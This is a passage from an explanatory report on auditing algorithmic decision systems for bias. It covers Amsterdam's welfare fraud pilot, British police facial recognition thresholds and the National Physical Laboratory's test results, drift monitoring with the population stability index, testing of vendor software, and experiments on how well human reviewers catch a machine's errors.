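| First model | 30% more likely for non-Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely for non-Western as for Western nationalities | 14% more likely for men |
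| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | City made no correction for sex |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | More likely for Dutch applicants | 22% more likely for women |

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model was meant to reduce investigations while finding more of the applications that needed one. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that reweighting had widened this gap. The city had not included parents in its bias analysis. An audit can only find unfairness between the groups it compares, and correcting the data for one group can make outcomes worse for another.

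Lighthouse suggests that the model flagged too many cases because its threshold was set too low, which would be consistent with training data in which more than half the cases deserved investigation. Raising the threshold could have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That would be about 22% more women than men, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated the sexes equally. A city planning such a pilot should work out beforehand how many applications it needs to distinguish bias from chance.

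Accounts of the pilot also differ on whether the city could still compare the model with its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, which made comparison impossible. If Lighthouse is right, Amsterdam gave up this benchmark just when the model began to affect real people.

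Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the project wanted more time, perhaps another 12 months. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

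Stopping was reasonable on the performance figures alone, because the model led to more investigations without selecting them any better. But stopping did not end the bias, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis also tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Missing, stale and altered records

Missing data is easier to find than bias. The auditor can count the blanks in each field separately for each group. Recent immigrants, for example, may have no local income history, and software that treats a blank as zero will misjudge many of them. The problem is worse if data cleaning hides the blanks before anyone counts them, so the auditor should check the original records as well as the cleaned file.

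Stale records, such as a photograph kept after a court has withdrawn the warrant, are a particular problem for watchlists. Each entry needs a reason, a source and an expiry date, and staff should compare the list with current court and custody records shortly before using it. Inspectors found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of press coverage.

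To detect tampering, the deployer can keep a log of changes that the people making them cannot edit. It can also store a hash of each approved file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if they do. Comparing hashes will not detect a record that was false when it was entered, so the auditor still needs to check samples against the original evidence.

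Before British police delete a live watchlist at the end of an operation, they could record how many people were on it, why they were included, and the totals by age, sex and ethnicity. An auditor could later check whether the force had filled the list mostly with one group, without the force having to keep anyone's photograph.

### When officers choose whose face to scan

Live inputs can be biased even if the model and the watchlist are sound. Gwent Police's *Policy on law enforcement processing under Part 3 Data Protection Act 2018* describes officer-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer photographs someone with a smartphone and software compares the face with a predetermined watchlist. The officer chooses whom to photograph, and that choice can introduce bias before the software runs.

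In 2025 South Wales Police scanned 257 adults and 14 children in this way, including two children under ten. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those chosen but about 7% of the area's population. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises these figures from a Guardian report based on police data that Big Brother Watch obtained.

| Basis for comparison | Ethnic minority share | Expected number out of 271 |
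|---|---|---|
| Population of the area | about 7% | about 19 |
| People arrested in the area | 11% | about 30 |
| People chosen for scans | 24% | about 65 (actual) |

Officers scanned ethnic minority people at about four times the rate of everyone else relative to population, and at about two and a half times the rate relative to arrests. The force noted that the number of searches was small, but a count of 65 would very rarely occur by chance when 30 were expected.

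Neither comparison is ideal. The population figure doesn't account for who was in the places where officers were working. Arrests, like scans, depend on whom officers choose to stop, so if officers arrest too many people from one group, scanning that group more often will look normal. Arrests are also irrelevant to some scans, since about one in ten was for a suspected missing person and officers used the app about once a fortnight to identify someone who had died.

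A better comparison would measure what share of each ethnic group officers scanned among people they needed to identify for the same reason. The force could also break down the results by ethnicity. Overall, 48% of matches led to an arrest and a third led to no further action. If scans of ethnic minority people produced useful matches less often, officers might be scanning them on weaker grounds, though differences in who is on the watchlist could also explain the gap.

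These choices do harm even if the algorithm has the same error rate for every group. If it wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 faces, a group that officers scan four times as often per head will have four times as many false matches per head. Retraining the model would not fix this disparity, because it comes from how often officers scan each group.

An outside audit can also miss this problem. The ICO audited the force's facial recognition in 2025 and confirmed that it complied with the law (Shipton, 2025, *Two Welsh police forces ‘are using Facial Recognition Technology lawfully’*). But the phone scans were then a new pilot, so the ICO only observed them and offered feedback. It made no formal recommendations about them, according to its *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report*. When the app launched, Big Brother Watch was already arguing that trial data showed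 police were disproportionately scanning ethnic minorities.

South Wales Police have acknowledged the concern and say they are reviewing their approach. The same question now arises in London, where Big Brother Watch (2026) reported in November that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trialling handheld scans. To answer it, the Met would have to record the reason for each scan and the person's ethnicity from the start.

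### Checking live inputs for drift

Drift is a change in live data that makes a system behave differently from how it did in testing. A common check is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category at two times. For each category, you subtract the old share from the new one and multiply the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the sum of these products:

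PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 20% of the images were taken in low light when a force tested its cameras, and 40% are now.

| Images | Old share | New share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 × ln(2) | 0.139 |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 × ln(0.75) | 0.058 |
| **Total PSI** | | | | **about 0.20** |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and 0.25 or more a significant change that requires action. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for significant change at 0.2, which is almost exactly the index in this example. Whether anyone responds to a doubling of low-light images should not depend on which rule is used.

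An index of 0.20 should trigger an investigation. Staff should first find out whether the light itself has changed, a camera has failed or someone has altered how the software measures brightness. They should then retest the system on low-light images and measure its error rates for each group. Until they have the results, the force can pause the affected camera or improve the lighting.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, argues that the usual bands have no statistical justification because they ignore sample size. Under the corrected test Ba recommends, an index of 0.20 could easily be due to chance if each period had only 20 images, but would be hard to attribute to chance with more than about 40. In one of Ba's simulations, balance enquiries rise from 25% to 33% of questions to a banking chatbot. The index is 0.036, which the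 usual bands class as "little change", yet with 5,000 questions in each period the change is clearly real.

Statistical significance alone is a poor guide, however, because even trivial changes are significant in very large samples. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a customer base that goes from 50% to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, a standard test detects the change, though few lenders would care about it. A monitoring team therefore needs to decide in advance how large a change would matter and how sure it wants to be that the change is real.

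Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Ba calculates that a weekly test with a 5% false positive rate has about a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a modest change in a very small category can dominate the index.

The check can miss slow changes if staff compare each week only with the one before. If the share of low-light images rises from 20% to 40% by one percentage point a week, every weekly index stays below 0.001. Comparing each week with the original test data avoids this problem, but only if the test data was representative. If it was not, a low index only means that the live data has the same fault.

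The index also does not show what caused a change or how it affects decisions. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that runs a credit check on everyone for marketing. Every customer's record then shows an extra enquiry, and a model that treats enquiries as a warning sign will rate all the customers as riskier, though none has become less likely to repay.

An overall index also cannot detect a change that affects groups in opposite directions. Suppose two equally large groups pass a camera, and at first 20% of each group's images are in low light. Later the share is 40% for one group and zero for the other. The overall share is still 20%, so the index is zero, although one group now has all the low-light images. To find this change, the force would have to calculate the index separately for each group, which again requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

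## Testing the algorithm and its code for unequal errors

An algorithm can make more mistakes on one group than on another even when the records it searches are correct and up to date. Testers check for this by running the system on cases with known answers and counting the errors for each group. One of the most detailed public examples is the National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test of the face search in Britain's Police National Database.

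The database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Officers search it with a "probe", an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's CCTV. British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectors' figures reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID software.

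### How the laboratory counted errors

The person in a probe may or may not have a photograph in the database, and the software can go wrong in either case. The National Physical Laboratory therefore used two measures:

- **True positive identification rate.** Among searches for people who are in the database, this is the share in which the software returns the right person.
- **False positive identification rate.** Among searches for people who are not in the database, this is the share in which the software returns anyone at all with a score above the threshold.

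The second rate counts searches, not faces, so a search that returns one wrong face counts the same as a search that returns fifty.

To know the right answers, the laboratory needed people whose identity was certain. It used photographs of 401 volunteers that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and those under 18 were police cadets. Each volunteer posed for custody-style photographs and for pictures on a smartphone and a digital camera, and nearly all also took selfies.

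The laboratory put one custody-style photograph of each volunteer among about 180,000 "filler" images, which were real custody photographs of Asian, Black and White women and men in roughly equal numbers. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the database and 3,914 without it. In the searches without it, any face that scored above the threshold was a mistake.

### What the threshold did to each group

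With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But software with no threshold also returns faces when the person is not in the database, and all of those are wrong. The table shows the laboratory's results at different thresholds.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
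| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A test that compared ethnic groups without separating women from men would have missed this difference. The rate also differed by age: it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

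At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the software found fewer true matches. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. The laboratory considers that a missed match generally has little impact on the person in the probe. But it can greatly affect other people, such as the victim of an attacker whom police fail to identify. Police also use these searches to identify missing people.

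The setting of 0.85 looks like a good compromise because it found 97.4% of true matches and the differences in false positives were not statistically significant. However, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women. A test with fewer volunteers would have found even fewer significant differences, so a supplier who reports "no significant bias" should also say how many people it tested and how large a difference the test could have detected.

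Ratios between groups also need care. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that at certain settings false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women. At a setting of 0.80, the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. The 0.1% figure appears to come from a single volunteer, so the ratio could easily have been 30 or 300. The gap of about ten percentage points is better established, though its margin of error is about five points either way.

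At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, which sounds fairer even though 72% of the searches for Black women returned a wrong face at that setting, against 15% for White women. Anyone judging a claim about unequal errors should therefore ask for the error rates as well as the ratio.

### Who becomes a suspect

A false positive in a retrospective search mainly harms somebody in the database, who may become a potential suspect for a crime they had nothing to do with. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so the effect of the bias depends partly on whose faces police search for.

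The laboratory estimated this effect by assuming that police search for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. The next table compares each group's share of arrests, calculated from the numbers in the laboratory's report, with its share of the wrong top-ranked candidates at a threshold of 0.70.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
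| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the wrong candidates was about nine times their share of arrests, though White men were still the largest group. When the laboratory assumed equal numbers of searches for all six groups, Black women's share rose from 9% to 37%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias does.

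### What the test did not cover

The volunteers' photographs were generally good, with faces in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes. Real probes include blurred images and pictures of several people, as auditors found during the November 2026 police inspection that Bot Mutiny summarised. Custody photographs can also be years old, whereas the volunteers' all came from one 2022 collection. Poor or old images tend to lower the scores of true matches.

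The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, so its false positive rate at a given threshold is probably higher, as it would be with a longer watchlist. The effect on the gap between groups is harder to predict. The test database had as many Black women as White men, and a database with relatively few Black women would contain fewer lookalikes for them.

This test, like the laboratory's live facial recognition tests, left out human review. Police inspectors found that some investigators did not check possible matches enough.

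It is also unclear which row of the first table describes actual police use. The Home Office wrote in its *Summary* (2025) of the results that the software found over 99% of true matches "at the operational setting used by police", but did not name the setting. In the test, the rate reached 99% only at settings of about 0.80 or below. The Home Office also wrote that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". That wording understates the problem for Black women if the police setting is near 0.80, where the software wrongly returns a match in about one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database.

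### Police chiefs raise the threshold and lower it again

According to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2026), the Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that would greatly reduce it. Wilding and Boffey found in the council's documents that it reversed the decision the following month.

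The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". The council acknowledged in its documents that the change had significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but it also recorded a significant loss of operational effectiveness.

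The forces' concern was reasonable, because a search that misses a violent offender leaves that person free to attack someone else. The Home Office added that trained officers carefully review results before taking further action. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, replied that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and pointed out that wrong matches divert police resources. The campaign group Liberty (2025) called it "deeply troubling" that police had kept expanding a system they knew was biased.

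To weigh these arguments, we would need to know how many of the lost leads were right. The 56% figure shows how often the software returned a candidate, not how often that candidate was the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven true matches in 100. In police use, three-quarters of the searches that had produced a potential match stopped doing so. Perhaps most of the lost candidates were wrong, or perhaps poor images gave many true matches low scores. Forces could have checked by randomly sampling the searches that produced candidates only at the lower threshold and recording how many led to a confirmed identification. Without such a check, neither side can show how many fewer crimes police would have solved with the higher threshold.

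As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. Four police and crime commissioners and deputy mayors, who oversee forces on the public's behalf, attributed the lack of known harm to luck rather than design. They also criticised the authorities for not telling the affected communities (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*).

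The data protection regulator also learned of the bias late. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, its deputy commissioner said that the office had found out only the previous week, about 20 months after the Home Office received the first findings, although the regulator had been in regular contact with the department and the police throughout. To prevent such delays, a deployer should agree before testing begins when it will publish the results and which regulators it will notify, because it has much less incentive to make these commitments once the results are embarrassing.

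### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and almost the same database. Idemia's scores use a different scale, on which every true match scored at least 3,981 and no wrong match scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores gave no errors in any group.

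Outside that range, the errors were again unequal. At a threshold of 2,010, the software returned a wrong face in 9.1% of searches for Black women and 3.2% of searches for White women, although the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. At a threshold of 7,727, it found 98.3% of Asian men but only 90.2% of Black women. The new algorithm performed far better overall than the old one, and with good photographs police could choose from a wide range of safe settings.

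A result of zero errors is also uncertain. By a common rule of thumb, if an error never occurs in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. The test included 60 Black women and roughly 590 searches for them that had no true match. If those searches were fully independent, the true false positive rate would probably be below about 0.5%. But repeated photographs of the same woman are likely to give similar results. If we count each woman only once, the limit rises to about 5%.

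Police use will also involve worse photographs and a larger database. If many true matches score below 3,052 because the images are blurred, forces will again have a reason to lower the threshold into the range where errors are unequal. The Home Office should therefore decide in advance who may change the threshold, what evidence they need and whom they must tell.

The Home Office had planned to test the new algorithm in operation in early 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, calls the algorithm "highly accurate and without bias" and promises that forces can start rolling it out in 2027, about three years after the first warning about the old algorithm. The laboratory's results support that description only within the range of thresholds it tested and for the kind of photographs it used. The government also intends to require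 independent testing of law enforcement technology for bias by age, sex and race.

### Why fairness measures conflict

A system with equal error rates across groups can still treat them unequally by another reasonable measure. Suppose a welfare office uses software to find claims with serious errors. Groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, but 10% of claims in A contain serious errors, compared with 5% in B. In both groups, the software catches 80% of the claims with errors and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

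| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with serious errors | 100 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong flags | 45 | 47.5 |
| All flags | 125 | 87.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 46% |

A claimant with a correct claim faces the same 5% risk of a wrong flag in either group. Yet a flag on someone in group A is probably right, while a flag on someone in group B is probably wrong. With *b* for the base rate, *h* for the share of bad claims caught and *f* for the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

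bh ÷ (bh + (1 − b)f)

If *h* and *f* are the same for both groups, flags are less reliable for the group with the lower base rate, unless the software makes no false positives.

The office could try to make the flags equally reliable for both groups. If it still caught 40 bad claims in group B, it would have to reduce the wrong flags there from 47.5 to 22.5, a false positive rate of about 2.4%. Honest claimants in group A would then be about twice as likely to get a wrong flag as those in group B. Raising the threshold for group B would probably also miss more of its bad claims, which would create another inequality. Using different thresholds for different groups may itself be unlawful discrimination.

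A third standard would be to flag the same share of each group. The software flags 12.5% of group A and 8.75% of group B, and an office that insisted on equal shares would have to ignore the difference in base rates. Amsterdam's measure is the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, which here is 4.5% for group A and 4.75% for group B.

The choice of measure depends on what a flag does to people. If it triggers a home visit or suspends a payment, equal false positive rates give honest people in both groups the same protection. Reviewers also need to know how reliable the flags are in each group, because a reviewer who has learned from group A that most flags are right will trust flags in group B too much. The office should choose its main measure before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever one makes the system look fair, and should publish the others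 alongside it.

The base rates themselves can also mislead if, as in the example of the two districts, investigators have checked one group more thoroughly.

### What reading the code can reveal

Code review, in which someone other than the programmer reads the software's instructions, is most useful for systems that follow written rules. For example, a fraud filter might add 20 points to a claimant's score if they have less than 12 months of local income history, and refer everyone with more than 50 points to an investigator. A reviewer can see at once that this rule will raise the scores of recent immigrants, and can also check whether the software treats missing income records as zero.

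Reading the code can also find rules that tests are likely to miss. If a faulty rule affects one claimant in 50,000, a random test of 4,000 claimants has about a 92% chance of including none of the people affected. A reviewer might notice the rule in a few minutes.

An auditor can confirm from the code that a model does not use a particular field, such as nationality, but not that nationality has no effect on its results, because other fields may act as proxies, as they did in Amsterdam.

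Default settings need a separate check because administrators can often change a threshold or the maximum number of candidates without editing the code. The police chiefs' decisions in 2024 changed how fairly the face search worked, although the algorithm stayed the same. A reviewer who had approved the code beforehand would not have known about either decision. An auditor should therefore compare the live system's settings with those the testers used.

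Code review reveals much less about software that has learned from examples. A face-comparison model consists largely of numbers, often millions of them, that a computer has adjusted during training. The laboratory had to run the searches to find that Cognitec's model had a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, because nobody could have predicted those rates by reading the model.

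Testers can also submit matched pairs of invented welfare applications, identical except for one field, such as the number of recorded addresses, and see whether the score changes. This works for both written rules and learned models. It is harder with faces, since changing a person's apparent age or ethnicity in a photograph usually changes other things too.

### New versions need new tests

Version control keeps a dated record of every change to a system, including who made it and why, and lets staff restore earlier versions. For automated decisions, the record should cover the model and settings as well as the code. If someone complains about a match from a year ago, the police can then find out which version produced it and, if they have lawfully kept the images, run the search again.

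A deployer that doesn't update its system may miss reductions in bias. UK police were still using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, released in 2020, on the Police National Database when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said that later updates had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) partly support this. Cognitec's false match rate for its worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 update to 0.5% with a 2024 algorithm. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and used it until 2025 without updating it.

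Automatic updates are also risky. A new version can be more accurate on average and still do worse for one group. It may also calculate scores differently, so the old threshold may no longer have the same effect. Before switching, the deployer should run both versions on the same test cases, compare the results for each group and set a new threshold. It should also keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

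Essex Police made a related mistake with live facial recognition. The force said that a threshold of 0.6 or above would give equal false positive rates across all demographic groups. According to Computer Weekly, campaigners objected that this figure came from the laboratory's test of an NEC algorithm, which Essex did not use. The threshold has worked well for the Metropolitan Police, who do use NEC's software. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of that force's 2,077 alerts at 0.6 in 2024–25 were correct. But a score of 0.6 from one company's algorithm may not represent the same degree of similarity as 0.6 from another's.

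Essex Police later paused its deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). No law specified which threshold or technology British police had to use, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*.

### Testing software whose code is secret

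Suppliers often refuse to disclose their code, but outsiders can still test what the software does. Idemia gave the laboratory a program that could process the photographs and run the searches, and the laboratory measured the errors without needing to know how the algorithm worked. Somebody must then verify that the tested program is the same as the one police will use. One way is to compare the hashes of the model files, if the supplier delivers the same files to the laboratory and the police.

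Public test results may be for a different product. Cognitec's most recent entry in the NIST tests came from another series of algorithms, whose accuracy the company placed between that of the old police version and the current one. A buyer who relied on that entry would have overestimated the accuracy of the software British police were running.

Evidence from suppliers also needs independent support. In a February equality assessment, Essex Police (2026) list US government test results that the supplier provided during procurement, along with a Cambridge University study and an outside audit by BSI, the British standards body. A supplier can send only favourable results, so studies designed by the force or an outside body deserve more weight, as long as they tested the same version under similar conditions.

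Testers should also hold back some images. The laboratory has used the same volunteers' photographs to test algorithms from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. If suppliers obtained those images, or received detailed results from repeated tests, they could adjust their software to do well on these 401 people without improving it for everyone else.

A deployer has the most leverage before it signs the contract. It can require advance notice of every update, permission to test each version and publish the results by group, and confidential inspection of the rules and default settings. The *Bridges* ruling makes these terms especially important for public bodies in Britain.

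## How well reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

The National Physical Laboratory's tests of face search left out the officers who check the results. Judging a reviewer requires both the catch rate, which is the share of the machine's mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and the wrongful override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Either rate can mislead without the other, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every mistake. The AI Act does not require deployers to measure these rates, so most of the evidence comes from experiments, in which researchers know the right answers in advance.

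### Reviewers who pick up the machine's bias

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to shortlist candidates for 16 jobs, ranging from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers made the candidates about equally qualified and signalled their race through names and club memberships. They simulated the AI's recommendations to control how strongly it favoured one group.

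Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common American stereotypes or contradicted them. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias.

Because the candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by following the AI, and they might have resisted more if it had recommended someone plainly worse. It also meant that no single choice was a mistake a second reviewer could have corrected, since the bias was visible only in the pattern of choices.

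Experienced professionals also let an AI's bias affect their choices in an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The applicants were more than 500 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and, in a separate game, decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

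About a third of the professionals received no AI advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

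Participants followed the generic model just as often as the fair one. They also rated the two models as equally fair, despite the warning, according to the full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model, although in the full report this reversal appears mainly among male participants. The generic model also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair model did not remove the existing bias against Italians among German participants, who could still act on their own preferences.

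### People also distrust good advice

However, even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers therefore describe their main result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

This reluctance cost the participants money. The table compares the average performance of the applicants they chose with that of the applicants they would have chosen if they had always followed the AI.

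| | Hiring: sums completed | Lending: points repaid on a loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Professionals with generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Generic AI's advice, always followed | 64.8 | 119.8 |
| Professionals with fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Fair AI's advice, always followed | 61.2 | 114.9 |

Real advice might be less valuable than this, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, and the models could be less accurate on new ones.

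Still, weak influence was enough to pass the model's bias on to people's decisions. If advice changes only a few decisions in a hundred, but nearly always in the same direction, it can disadvantage a group without making the decisions noticeably more accurate.

In the résumé experiment, the machine's recommendations influenced people much more, perhaps because the candidates were so alike that the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker. The professionals could compare incomes, education and interview scores, and had opinions about all of them. How much people rely on a machine seems to depend heavily on the task, so the share of mistakes reviewers catch in one setting is a poor guide to how many they will catch in another.

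### Checking an answer that may be wrong

In some experiments the machine gives wrong answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them discuss each one with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model got 75% of the questions right, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers.

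Reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. A small loss on the questions the model got right could explain this. For example, if the arguments raised people's accuracy by 15 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the model was wrong, and lowered it by five points on the other three-quarters, the two effects would cancel. A deployer that introduces a similar check therefore needs to measure both how often reviewers catch the model's errors and how often they override correct answers.

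In a second study, participants became more confident in the model's longer answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, would produce this result. A record of a reviewer's searches is therefore weak evidence that they checked an answer critically.

A medical experiment allows a more direct estimate of the catch rate. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked the same 200 knee scans for a ruptured ligament, once with AI advice and once without, with a two-week break in between. Before the test, the researchers showed them examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to trust it when it reported low confidence.

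With the AI's help, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, which also exceeded the AI's own accuracy of about 91%. The experiment's counts also let readers separate the scans the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| | AI right (about 91% of readings) | AI wrong (about 9% of readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians correct without AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians correct with AI | 99% | 67% |

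The clinicians caught about two-thirds of the AI's mistakes. On their own, they had diagnosed 77% of the same scans correctly, so seeing the wrong diagnosis made them less accurate. They overrode a correct AI diagnosis in less than 1% of cases.

The researchers attributed 45.5% of the 290 errors made with AI help to automation bias. In these 132 of 8,000 readings, a clinician had been right alone but gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's wrong one. The percentage is high partly because clinicians made far fewer errors with AI help than without it, when they made about 1,020. The AI corrected a clinician's mistake in 833 readings.

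The experiment counted every change from a right diagnosis to a wrong one as automation bias if the AI was also wrong, but the AI probably did not cause some of these 132 changes. People give inconsistent answers on hard scans, and in about 60 other readings, clinicians changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one even though the AI was wrong.

None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards believed the AI had misled them. Gaudeul's team also found no relationship between how much the professionals said they relied on the AI and how much they actually did. Asking reviewers whether they check properly is therefore not a good way to find out.

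### Earlier experiments

Other medical studies found larger effects. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. It also reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

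Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The clinicians in the knee experiment did much better, possibly because they had received explicit warnings and could see the AI's confidence level.

A team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan found that systematically biased models reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, according to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. When the models also explained their predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points, so the explanations did little to help clinicians notice the bias.

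In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict the risk of releasing criminal defendants before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk scores predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge how accurate the algorithm was. Seeing the scores also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for White defendants.

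### Checking the faces that software finds

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people who check face-search results. The software screened passport applications for fraud by comparing each new photograph with a large database and listing the most similar faces. Participants decided whether anyone on the list was the person in the photograph.

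Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than the students, but specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, did about 20 percentage points better. The officers had apparently learned little from years of routine use, perhaps because they seldom found out whether their decisions were right.

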